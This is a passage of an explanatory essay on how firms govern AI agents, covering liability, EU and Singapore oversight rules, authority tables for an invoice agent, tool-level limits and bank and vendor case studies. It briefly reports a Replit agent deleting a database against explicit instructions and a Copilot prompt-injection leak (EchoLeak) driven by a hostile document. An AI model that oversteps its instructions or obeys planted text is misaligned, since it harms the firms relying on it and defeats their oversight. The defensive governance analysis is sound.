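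Claims for carelessness may leave a gap. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. This vicarious liability depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong. Software cannot be negligent, so someone harmed by an AI agent would generally have to show that the firm itself was careless, or find another ground such as a contract. A firm could then be liable for a good clerk's negligent mistake but not for the same mistake by a well-tested agent. AB 316 does not remove this gap, because it takes away a defence without adding a new ground for claims. Courts could close the gap by demanding a high standard of care from firms that use agents, or legislators could do so by treating an agent's acts as the firm's own.

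A court may also treat the company that supplies an AI, rather than the software itself, as an agent in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent when its software rejected people. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it suggests that when a firm hands a decision to a supplier's software, the supplier may be held responsible too.

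### Oversight duties in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

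Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the duties will probably cover an agent that a bank uses to decide on personal loans. The list does not include matching a company's invoices, so the invoice agent would probably fall outside the duties even then.

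People are still protected despite the delay, because a duty to oversee a system is separate from responsibility for what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan-servicing agent that wrongly freezes customers' accounts. A human reviewer approved the freezes, at a rate of three hundred proposals a day. Under EU and Indian data protection law, the organisation that decides how to use the personal data remains accountable even though the reviewer approved each freeze.

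A reviewer with 300 proposals to check in 360 minutes would have 72 seconds for each. The book borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 term for such a person, "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the reviewer absorbs the blame for a system they had neither the information nor the authority to control. In such a case, a long record of approvals is better evidence that the oversight was badly designed than that it worked.

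A named owner for every agent, as Wiles and colleagues recommend, could turn into the same thing. If a firm makes an accounts manager answer for the invoice agent but lets the IT department choose the model and gives the manager only a minute to read each memo, it has someone to blame but is no less likely to make a wrong payment. The owner needs the power to limit what the agent does or switch it off, and enough time to read the memos. In the loan example, the error began earlier, when the agent relied on something it had inferred about the customer, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes fixing the problem at that stage. If the invoice agent keeps confusing two suppliers with similar names, someone should correct the supplier records, regardless of who approved the last payment.

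## Deciding how much authority an agent gets

An accounts manager who is responsible for the invoice agent needs to know exactly what it may do. "Handle supplier invoices" is too broad to approve or refuse as a whole, because it covers both reading a scanned page and sending money to a new bank account. A firm can approve or refuse each action separately.

### A proposal from Google DeepMind

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for deciding how much authority to give an agent. They describe a task by eleven characteristics, including its complexity, its cost and how subjective its standard of success is.

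The characteristics that matter most for authority are consequence, verifiability and reversibility. Consequence, which Tomašev and colleagues call criticality, is how much harm a failure would do. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether the work is right. A program can check code by running tests, for example, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but Tomašev and colleagues count sending one to an outsider as irreversible, along with making a trade or deleting a database.

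Tomašev and colleagues also borrow ideas from the study of organisations. Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a gap in rank or experience so wide that a junior pilot does not challenge a captain's mistake. An agent may similarly carry out a request that it should have questioned. A "zone of indifference" is the range of orders that a worker follows without thinking. When agents pass work down a chain, a small misunderstanding can travel the whole way because each one complies. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request even if it breaks no rule.

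They conclude from contingency theory, which holds that no single structure suits every organisation, that oversight should vary with the task. They also conclude from transaction cost economics that checking an agent's work on a high-stakes task may cost so much that having a person do the task would be cheaper. Some other tasks are so small and predictable that the procedure would cost more than the work is worth.

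Their most practical rule is to delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and to split other tasks into smaller ones that can be verified. For example, it is hard to verify a settlement of a dispute with a supplier, but an agent could find the delivery record and compare the price with the contract, which are both easy to check, and leave a clerk to judge the supplier's explanation. Splitting does not always help, since judging the explanation may be the difficult part of the job.

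Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiment with it. Much of their paper concerns future markets in which agents bid for work, put down deposits and prove their results cryptographically, conditions very different from those in an accounts office. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, also argue for borrowing from organisations, but warn that the ideas need adapting because language models do not consistently keep to an assigned role over long exchanges. They suggest testing any such principle by checking whether a system performs better on a set of tasks with it than with a baseline principle. Until someone runs that comparison for the DeepMind framework, firms should probably treat it as a good list of things to consider.

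### Choosing between automatic action, approval and prohibition

A firm can turn the three characteristics into a short procedure:

1. List every action the task needs, including messages to other people.
2. Rate each action for consequence, verifiability and reversibility.
3. Choose whether the agent may act automatically, must wait for approval or may not act at all.
4. Write down when the agent must pass a case to a person, and to whom.
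5. Name the person who answers for each action.

The ratings determine the choice in the third step. An action can be automatic if a mistake would do little harm, or if someone will notice the mistake in time to undo it easily. If a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, a person should approve the action beforehand. But approval helps only if that person can tell from the available evidence whether the action is right. If they can't, the firm should give the action to a person instead of the agent, and that person should use information from another source.

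| Action | Harm from a mistake | Checking it | Undoing it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Low | Easy, against the document | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Request missing papers | Low | Easy | Nobody can recall the email, but a correction usually suffices | Automatic, with a fixed template and an address already on file |
| Schedule a payment | Moderate | Mostly easy | Easy until the firm releases the money | Automatic if the order, price and delivery all match |
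| Release money | High | Fairly easy with the papers attached | Hard | A manager approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Very high | Hard without phoning the supplier | Easy to correct the record, hard to recover money already sent | Prohibited |

The last two rows show why verifiability matters. A manager who approves a payment can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record. A manager asked to approve new bank details would see the new account number and a letter from the supplier, but a fraudster could send the same letter. So the agent may report that a supplier has asked for a change, but a clerk has to phone the supplier on a known number to confirm the request and then make the change.

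The second row is more debatable. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which firms should consider human approval. Taken literally, that would have a clerk approve every request for a missing order number, which seems excessive. An email that asks for a document can do little harm, but one that accepts a higher price could bind the firm. The firm can split "send email" into two actions, automating requests that follow the template and requiring approval for anything else.

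Rating actions one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Reading a document is harmless by itself, but an agent that reads a hostile document and can also write to anyone might send out private data, as Copilot could before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. For the invoice agent, one route runs from the supplier's PDF through the model to the outgoing email, and the fixed template and known addresses are meant to block it.

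The escalation rule for scheduling might require the agent to hold an invoice if the price differs from the order by more than 2%, if two orders match it, if the supplier is new or if the document mentions different bank details. The harness can test most of these conditions itself, which is safer than relying on the model to flag its own uncertainty. Each held invoice goes to a particular clerk. If nobody responds, the payment waits, in line with IMDA's advice to refuse an action by default when the approver is unreachable. The firm may occasionally pay a late fee, but that usually costs less than paying the wrong account.

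The accounts payable manager could answer for the first four actions, and whoever maintains the supplier records could answer for the fifth. *Working with agents*, a guide from GitLab, which sells software development tools, warns that people tend to stop doing reviews under time pressure unless the workflow requires them. The payment system should therefore block any payment the manager has not approved.

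Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, describes a similar procedure in a case study that IMDA published. Before giving its internal IT requests to an agent, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of requests with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of these. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

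Dayos built the agent's platform and reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but no error rates. Some of its ratings look generous. It rates password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but if an impostor requests a reset, changing the password again later does not undo what the impostor read or copied.

### Controls outside the model

These decisions do little to limit an agent if they exist only in its instructions. Lemkin told Replit's agent eleven times not to change anything, and it still deleted his database. IMDA advises firms to prefer limits that work the same way every time, such as removing the agent's access to a tool, over telling the model not to use it. Most of the necessary controls already exist for staff or ordinary software, but agents need stricter versions of nearly all of them.

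| Control | Existing version | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | A login for each employee | The record also shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Limited permissions | Access according to job role | Access lasts only as long as the task |
| Limits outside the model | Required fields and database permissions | Limits also cover amounts, recipients and individual records |
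| Complete records | A log of changes to accounts | The log also includes what the agent read and every action it attempted |
| Spending caps | Signing limits | Daily totals and token use need caps as well as single payments |
| Stopping and undoing | Suspending a login, restoring a backup | The stop must reach any other agents that the first one started |

If an agent works under a clerk's login, the log does not show which of them changed a record. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and keeping the identities in one register. The person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it more access than they have. IMDA says current identity systems handle agents poorly because they are generally designed for one individual with fixed permissions. An agent might act for three clerks in one morning and start two other agents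 to help. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent pass on only the access each helper needs, so a helper that looks up delivery records would not acquire the right to schedule payments.

Employees usually keep their access for months because requesting it for every job would be tedious. Software can request and receive access in seconds, so a firm can give an agent access to one supplier's record for one invoice, then revoke it. Tomašev and colleagues call for this "just-in-time" access in high-stakes work. It limits the damage when someone tricks a program into misusing access it legitimately holds, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. An agent can still be tricked while it has access, but it can then affect only one supplier.

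The strongest limits on an agent are built into the tools it uses. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this "tool fencing". The tool checks each request and rejects any outside its limits, whatever the model has produced. For example, a firm could build a payment-scheduling tool that accepts only an invoice number and a date, and always takes the bank account from the supplier's record. Hidden text in an invoice could still make the agent schedule a payment it shouldn't, but could not redirect the money to a stranger's account.

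Terminal 3, a privacy technology company in Hong Kong, uses a similar arrangement for payroll, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. A protected area of the hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay in that protected area, so the agent has no access to them. The company gives no results. A cap on the total would not catch an error that swapped two employees' pay, since the total would be the same.

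Similarly, a fraudster can get around a $500 cap on single payments by sending twenty invoices for $499 each, so the firm also needs a daily limit for each supplier and for the agent as a whole.

Users of agents already seem to want better limits on cost. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. A language model labelled each post with the part of the system it concerned and whether that part had met the user's needs. The part that tracks what a run consumes did worst of the 18, meeting users' needs in 35.3% of the posts about it. Users were also generally more satisfied with what the agent delivered than with supervising it, which suggests that agents have developed faster than their controls. However, Reddit users are not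 typical office staff, and the researchers checked only a small sample of the labels.

To stop an agent, the firm should cancel its access, not just tell it to stop, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. Tomašev and colleagues also want circuit breakers that automatically cancel the access of the agent and any helpers when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. Someone then has to look for half-finished work, such as payments the agent scheduled shortly before it stopped.

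An agent's actions are easier to undo if they do not take full effect immediately. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it final. Accounts departments have long done this with payment runs, where a scheduled payment is only a proposal until somebody releases the money. A firm could do the same with email by holding each message for ten minutes before sending it.

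While the agent is off, people have to process the invoices, so they need to stay in practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving them work that the agent would otherwise do. Those invoices cost more to process, and the firm can think of the extra cost as insurance.

### How a clean record can widen authority

A cautious firm will start with narrow limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable. Tomašev and colleagues call this "graduated authority", with value caps and compulsory oversight for agents that have not yet earned trust. GitLab advises widening an agent's autonomy only as far as people can verify its work. Neither states how many good results are enough to justify more autonomy, but a standard statistical rule gives a rough answer.

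Suppose an agent fails on a share p of cases and the cases are independent. The chance that it completes n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 cases without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%.

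Whether 1% is good enough depends on the cost of a failure. Using the earlier symbols, a review costs r, a fault that gets through costs L, and the reviewer passes a share f of faulty work. Reviewing a case therefore saves p(1 − f)L on average, and stops being worth its cost once p falls below r/((1 − f)L). Setting 3/n equal to that rate shows how many clean cases would justify dropping the review:

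n ≈ 3(1 − f)L/r.

The table uses the earlier figures of $10 for a review and a reviewer who misses a quarter of faults.

| Loss from one wrong payment | Failure rate at which review stops paying | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 6.7% | 45 |
| $500 | 2.7% | 113 |
| $5,000 | 0.27% | 1,125 |
| $50,000 | 0.027% | 11,250 |

This makes it attractive to cap the value of payments the agent can release without approval. The hypothetical firm with 1,000 invoices a month could let the agent release payments under $500 after just over a hundred cases without an error, provided a wrong payment loses no more than the amount paid. For $50,000 invoices, it would need almost a year of work without an error, even if every invoice were that large, so it would do better to keep the manager's approval.

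These figures are minimums because they assume that the checker finds every fault. A checker who misses a quarter of faults needs a third more cases to support the same claim. A single failure also raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An agent with one failure in 300 cases could therefore have a failure rate of 1.6%, and would need about 475 cases in total, with no further failure, to support a rate below 1%. The firm should not restart the count after each failure and wait for 300 clean cases in a row, because even an agent that fails too often will eventually have such a run.

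The record also has to include enough cases of each kind. In the earlier hypothetical month, 90% of invoices were routine, 6% were split deliveries and 4% were disputed. A typical run of 300 cases without a failure would include only 12 disputed invoices, so the failure rate on disputes could still be as high as 22%. For the 270 routine invoices, the upper limit would be about 1.1%. The firm could reasonably automate the routine invoices and keep a person involved in the disputes. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem in their imagined markets, where an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work.

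Similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Suppose the 300 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or never does. The firm then has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is about 10%. The failure rate for a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout could easily be that high.

A new model weakens the evidence further, because the clean cases came from a different system and the count has to start again. This is a serious problem for rare cases. At 40 disputed invoices a month, the firm would need seven and a half months to collect 300, and the supplier might well have replaced the model by then. The firm can build up a record faster by running the new model on old disputes, as it would when retesting.

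The calculation does not apply when someone is trying to cause a failure. A fraudster looks for the case the agent will get wrong, so thousands of honest requests to change bank details are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a forged one. The firm should keep that prohibition however good the agent's record is.

### A public office that dropped its approval step

Safin and Balta of fortiss, a research institute of the German state of Bavaria, describe an unnamed public-sector organisation that relaxed its oversight in this way. The organisation receives a steady stream of PDFs, receipts and emails with attachments. An agent decides which unit should deal with each item, writes a summary and emails it to that unit.

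The designers reused the organisation's existing document system but restricted the agent's access, so that it could read case records but not change anything unrelated to sorting and sending. They added tools for extracting text and sending email. One helper agent writes the summary. Another combines the summary with the output of the organisation's existing classification software and writes a justification for the chosen unit, whether or not a person will review the item.

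In one version of the design, a specialist had to approve the classification before the email went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers judged that it would misdirect too few items to justify checking every classification, so they left the approval step out of the version that went into use. That version sends an item to a specialist only when the classifier's confidence falls below a set level.

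This case suits automation because a misdirected item usually does little harm, and the person who receives it can see that it belongs elsewhere and forward it. Recipients therefore check every item as part of their ordinary work. Safin and Balta decided against write staging for the same reason, but say they would have used it if the agent had written directly to an official case record.

They rate the emails as reversible, whereas Tomašev and colleagues and IMDA treat sent messages as irreversible. The ratings probably differ because these emails go to colleagues, and a colleague can forward a stray receipt more easily than a firm can retrieve a message from an outsider. But forwarding an email does not undo the disclosure of someone's personal details to the wrong employee, which matters because the organisation has data protection duties. An urgent letter could also sit in the wrong unit's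 inbox past its deadline.

Safin and Balta do not report the classifier's accuracy, the confidence level or how many items were sent to the wrong place before and after the change. Their example shows that a regulated organisation accepted the arrangement, but readers cannot judge from it whether the organisation was right to drop the approval. As with any escalation rule, the organisation would need to sample the items it sent automatically to learn what the rule misses. The written justifications would not settle the matter either, because the helper agent writes them after seeing the classifier's output. They may be good arguments for a choice that the classifier made for some other reason. Safin and Balta say that their approach has yet to be tested across deployments.

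### What Singapore advises

IMDA updated its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers much the same ground as the DeepMind proposal but is far closer to what a firm could do now. The framework separates factors that make a failure more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, from those that make a failure more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. It also treats an outside supplier's agent as riskier if the firm cannot see how the agent works, which should concern most firms that rent their agents.

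IMDA's list of risk factors does not include verifiability, though the list does not claim to be complete. Elsewhere, IMDA says that reviewers need enough expertise to judge what the agent has done. An expert can spot faults in computer code that a beginner would miss, but even an experienced accounts manager cannot tell from the letter alone that a change of bank details is a good forgery.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, and suggests asking for a written reason before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. It also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. This is useful because no list of actions can cover everything an agent might try. Tomašev and colleagues add that too many requests would defeat the purpose of asking for approval.

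According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. This includes a firm using an invoice agent, but each organisation must decide how much risk is tolerable once controls are in place. IMDA sets no acceptable failure rate and no number of error-free cases after which an approval step can be removed. A firm has to set both itself, preferably before good early results make it optimistic.

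## How firms have handed multi-step work to agents

Firms that delegate work to agents usually publish how many agents they run, how much time they save and how satisfied their customers are, but rarely how often the agents fail. Most of these figures are self-reported, and some of the firms also sell agents. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Ransbotham and colleagues that she would like companies to share more about what goes wrong, because others could learn from it. Until they do, the most informative cases are those where an outsider has checked the firm's account or the firm later changed course.

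### Two banks

BNY, a large American bank that holds assets and processes payments for other institutions, calls some of its agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had more than 100 of them, with logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. Their work includes fixing problem payments and repairing code.

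The payment agents' work is much like the invoice agent's. According to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, they work out in minutes why a transaction is stuck, a task that took people hours. HR Grapevine (2025) describes an agent that finds a flaw in code, writes a patch and submits it to a manager for approval.

BNY runs several copies of each kind of digital employee and confines each copy to one team, so that no copy can see information from across the bank. In the invoice example, the Leeds office's copy would see only the Leeds suppliers. This limits what a fraudster could reach by deceiving one copy, but it does not protect against errors that all the copies share.

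The bank also logs every action and the agent's stated reason for it. The actions are more useful to record than the reasons, since an agent's explanations are unreliable.

Forrester reports that the number of digital employees at BNY rose from 70 to more than 130 in less than a year. The bank had 134 in February 2026, or one for every 359 of its roughly 48,100 human employees, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). It had about 140 by April, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). These counts are a poor measure of how much work the bank has delegated, because one agent might check ten payments a day and another ten thousand.

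BNY's operating figures are more useful, but they cover all its AI, including about 220 other systems. The bank says AI helps it take on new clients more than 20% faster and resolve compliance cases more than 30% faster, and that AI writes about 40% of its code. These self-reported figures measure speed and volume rather than accuracy.

Forrester attributes BNY's progress to the order of its steps. In 2023 the bank launched Eliza, a platform that gives staff access to models from several developers under one set of controls. It then trained its staff (more than 1,400 completed 40-hour courses in 2025), and only afterwards put digital employees into its core operations. That order seems sensible, but one bank's experience is not enough to show that it matters. Forrester's analysts had also worked with BNY for months. They cite the bank's profit growth as a sign of success, but its roughly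 130 agents probably explain very little of that growth.

BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, says the bank does not think of changes in headcount as a consequence of AI. Its headcount has fallen by about 10% since 2023, from roughly 53,400. Some of that fall probably came before the bank's first digital employee started in 2025, so the figures do not show whether AI reduced headcount.

By August 2026 BNY was describing its agents more like IT systems. Leigh-Ann Russell, the bank's chief information officer, said that BNY monitors digital employees with the rigour it expects across its technology, and that accountability always stays with people. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) presents BNY as an example of treating an agent as a colleague, but Russell's description fits a carefully run payment system at least as well.

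Truist, another American bank, divides its AI systems by risk. Chandra Kapireddy, its former head of generative AI, told Ransbotham and colleagues that a person stays in the loop for some uses, while some low-risk uses are "human-out-of-the-loop", meaning nobody approves each action. He doubted that any bank let AI affect decisions about customers without a person involved.

Ransbotham and colleagues take this split as evidence that agents need to be managed as both workers and tools. A simpler reading is that Truist requires approval for actions that could do serious harm and lets the others proceed without it. Banks already do this with people, by setting signing limits, and with software, by letting payments below a threshold go through automatically.

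Truist's later plans borrow much more from personnel management. In American Banker's *#34 Steve Hagerman's agentic vision for Truist's future*, the bank's chief information officer describes "digital teammates" that were in the last stage of a trial and that he expected to "hire" during 2026. An agent that oversteps its boundaries goes on a corrective action plan until he has given it more data. A successful agent can be promoted and given more authority, and an unneeded one is retired.

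Most of this is ordinary software maintenance described in terms used for staff. Truist would restrict a faulty system, try to fix it and restore its access. But comparing agents to staff could lead the bank to the wrong remedy. More data may not stop an agent from overstepping, whereas removing the permission it misused would. A high success rate on mostly easy cases would also not justify promoting an agent.

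In September 2026 Truist (2026) announced that it had fully deployed a more modest system across its call centres. An employee talks with the client, and the system writes a summary of the conversation within seconds. The system performs one fixed step, so it is not an agent. For at least a few minutes, the employee can check the summary fairly easily because they still remember what the client said, but a colleague who reads it a month later has no memory of the call to check it against.

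Goldman Sachs worked with Anthropic's engineers for six months before February 2026 on agents that account for trades and vet new clients, InvestmentNews reports. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, called such an agent a "digital co-worker" but said it was premature to assume that the departments doing this work would lose jobs.

### Klarna adds people and Salesforce adds rules

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI assistant for customer service in 2024 and paused hiring. At first the company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. By November 2025 it put the figure at 853 and the savings at $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The assistant handled two-thirds of enquiries, and people handled the rest.

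In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which had resulted in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again and promised that customers could always reach a person. Many news reports treated this as the failure of the best-known attempt to automate customer service.

Klarna's retreat was smaller than that. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new recruits would work remotely and choose their own hours, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would replace the few thousand people at outside contractors who already answered Klarna's customers, so they would mostly take over other people's work. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski also disputed the headlines and said that Klarna was giving AI more service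 work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. The rise from 700 to 853 supports him, if the company's estimates are right.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna's customers complained of generic answers and that the company had lost experienced staff. But Klarna says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Both could be true, because the assistant gets most of the simple questions. If customers rate its quick answer about a due date as highly as a person's help with a disputed purchase, that does not show the assistant would handle the dispute equally well. To find out, Klarna could randomly assign some questions of each kind to the assistant or a person and compare the results.

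The savings are also hard to confirm. In the third quarter of 2025, customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active customers rose 32% over the same period, so the quarterly cost per customer fell about 10%, from 49 cents to 44 cents. The drop is consistent with savings from AI, but growth alone could have produced some of it by spreading fixed costs over more customers.

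Klarna kept and expanded its human service tier. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was recruiting its keenest customers as part-time service staff. AI would handle basic service, while people would provide "VIP" service. Siemiatkowski said that satisfaction scores were "through the roof". He also said that nobody at Klarna had lost their job to AI, since the company had cut outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled, but Customer Experience Dive reports layoffs. The outsourcing cuts may also have left some contractors' employees without work.

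In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a separate assistant that finds a product and buys it for the customer (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). A purchase is harder to undo than an answer, but Klarna reduces the risk somewhat by not charging customers until the goods arrive, which gives them time to notice a mistaken order.

Salesforce, a business software company, uses its own agent product, Agentforce, to answer questions on its help site. The agent started in early 2025 and passes complex or urgent cases to people. Salesforce says that within months the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, with satisfaction scores that matched those of its staff. *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports that the total had reached 3 million by April 2026 and that the company put its savings at $100 million a year. All of these figures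 come from Salesforce, which sells the product.

If Salesforce's agent resolved 63% of 3 million conversations, it settled about 1.9 million. Yet the number of cases that reached the support department fell by only 170,000, or 8%, which is one fewer case for every eleven conversations the agent resolved. Salesforce gained customers over the period, so cases might otherwise have risen. But many of the people who asked the agent a question would probably have searched the help pages before, and never opened a case. A firm that counted each resolved conversation as work saved would greatly overestimate the benefit.

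The job figures are also hard to reconcile. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said in September 2025 that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). Salesforce later said it had moved "hundreds" of support engineers to other jobs and left other roles unfilled. A saving of $100 million spread over 4,000 people comes to $25,000 each, which seems low for a support employee. The figure may be low because Salesforce still employs some of them elsewhere, or because it has subtracted the cost of running the agent.

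Salesforce later moved parts of Agentforce from language models to fixed rules because its executives had become less confident in the models. Holmes and McLaughlin reported this loss of confidence in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, and The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* gives the reasons. The models' output varied at random, they didn't follow some instructions, and they strayed from the task when a customer asked about something else.

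Salesforce told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that this account oversimplified its approach. But its own marketing describes a similar approach, in which language models work out what a customer wants and "deterministic logic" carries out critical actions. In accounts payable, for example, the model would read a supplier's letter, and an ordinary program would decide whether the invoice, order and delivery record match.

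Salesforce kept the automation but let the model choose fewer of the steps. This moved its product back towards a scripted workflow, at least for the actions where mistakes do the most harm.

Salesforce had another agent write to hundreds of thousands of potential customers whom its sales staff had never had time to contact, and pass along those who seemed interested. Ferrazzi and Smith report that this "influenced" more than 3,200 sales opportunities. That is at most about 1.6% of the people contacted, and an influenced opportunity may not become a sale. Still, this was a sensible place to experiment, because an unsuccessful email did the company no harm apart from irritating people who did not want it.

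### Merged departments and agent managers

In late 2024 Moderna, the American vaccine maker, combined its technology and human resources departments under one executive, Tracey Franklin, rather than adding agents to its organisation chart. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company wanted to decide which tasks should go to people and which to software before it hired anyone or bought anything. By then staff had built thousands of customised versions of ChatGPT, most of which were probably closer to chatbots than to agents.

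The argument for merging IT and human resources is that buying an invoice agent and redefining the accounts clerk's job are one decision, but in most firms IT chooses the agent and human resources redefines the job. The argument against is that the two departments can usefully disagree. An IT manager may object that an agent has too much access, and a personnel manager may object that nobody has time to supervise it. A single executive in charge of both functions can overrule both objections.

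Moderna does not seem to have published any measure of whether the merged department assigns work better. Such a measure would be hard to produce, because sales of Moderna's Covid vaccine were falling and the company was also cutting costs and jobs.

A February 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review* proposed a smaller change, a new job called "agent manager". PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* summarises the duties: choosing performance measures tied to business results, monitoring output for accuracy and bias, auditing decisions against the firm's policies, and having the agent retrained when its performance slips. Without this job, responsibility is spread among developers, business units, IT and risk managers, so nobody acts until something has gone wrong.

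PYMNTS says the article recommends that firms supervise agents as if they were employees, but the duties it lists are mostly those of a factory quality manager. None of them involves motivating anyone, settling a quarrel or planning a career. Among the software it mentions, OpenAI's Frontier gives every agent an identity and a set of permissions. PYMNTS compares this to how personnel systems treat staff, though IT departments have long done the same for programs. Despite its headline, PYMNTS offers no measurements comparing productivity with and without strong oversight.

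Firms would also have to decide whether agent managers should work in a central team or in the departments that use the agents. A central specialist could compare many agents and would notice if a new model made all of them worse. But the accounts payable manager is already responsible for the payments and would know details the specialist would not, such as that one supplier always bills in two parts. In a reasonable arrangement, the manager would decide what the agent may do and the specialist would test it.

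Someone needs time to supervise agents. In the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 45% of organisations that used agents extensively expected to have fewer layers of middle management. Middle managers would be the natural supervisors because they are most likely to know both the work and the staff, so these firms may be planning to cut the jobs of the people they need to oversee agents.

IBM has delegated less. According to Brodsky in *When the AI agent joins the org chart*, the company's agents match job applicants to vacancies, draw up shortlists, and scan contracts to classify suppliers and flag risks, but people make the final decisions. An agent's shortlist can still strongly influence who is hired, because the manager never meets the applicants left off it.

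### Why one engineer could supervise the port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In 2026, agents rewrote Bun in another programming language while trying to keep its behaviour the same. The rewrite involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer.

The engineer cannot have read it all, because that would have meant reading more than one line every second, twelve hours a day, for eleven days. The engineer could cover about fifty workflows, compared with three agents for a reviewer of disputed invoices in the earlier example, only because something other than a person did most of the checking.

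A port is unusually well suited to that because the old program is a complete specification. For any input, the new version should do what the old one did. Nobody has to decide what a good result would look like, which the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did very badly.

Bun also had a large collection of automated tests before the port began. Many are JavaScript programs that Bun runs, so they check its behaviour from the outside and work whatever language Bun is written in. Its developers also use tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to be compatible with. Other people wrote those tests for another purpose, so they are less likely to miss the same errors that an agent or Bun's own developers would miss.

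The work could also be divided, because a large program consists of many files that agents can translate separately. When a translated file fails to compile or fails a test, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Until the developers release the new version, they can fully reverse any mistake, because users still have the old one.

A port that passes tests written for the old version may still have a security hole that the old version lacked, or code that no person understands well enough to change later. How quickly the port was finished doesn't show how many such faults users will find. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it benefits if the port looks successful.

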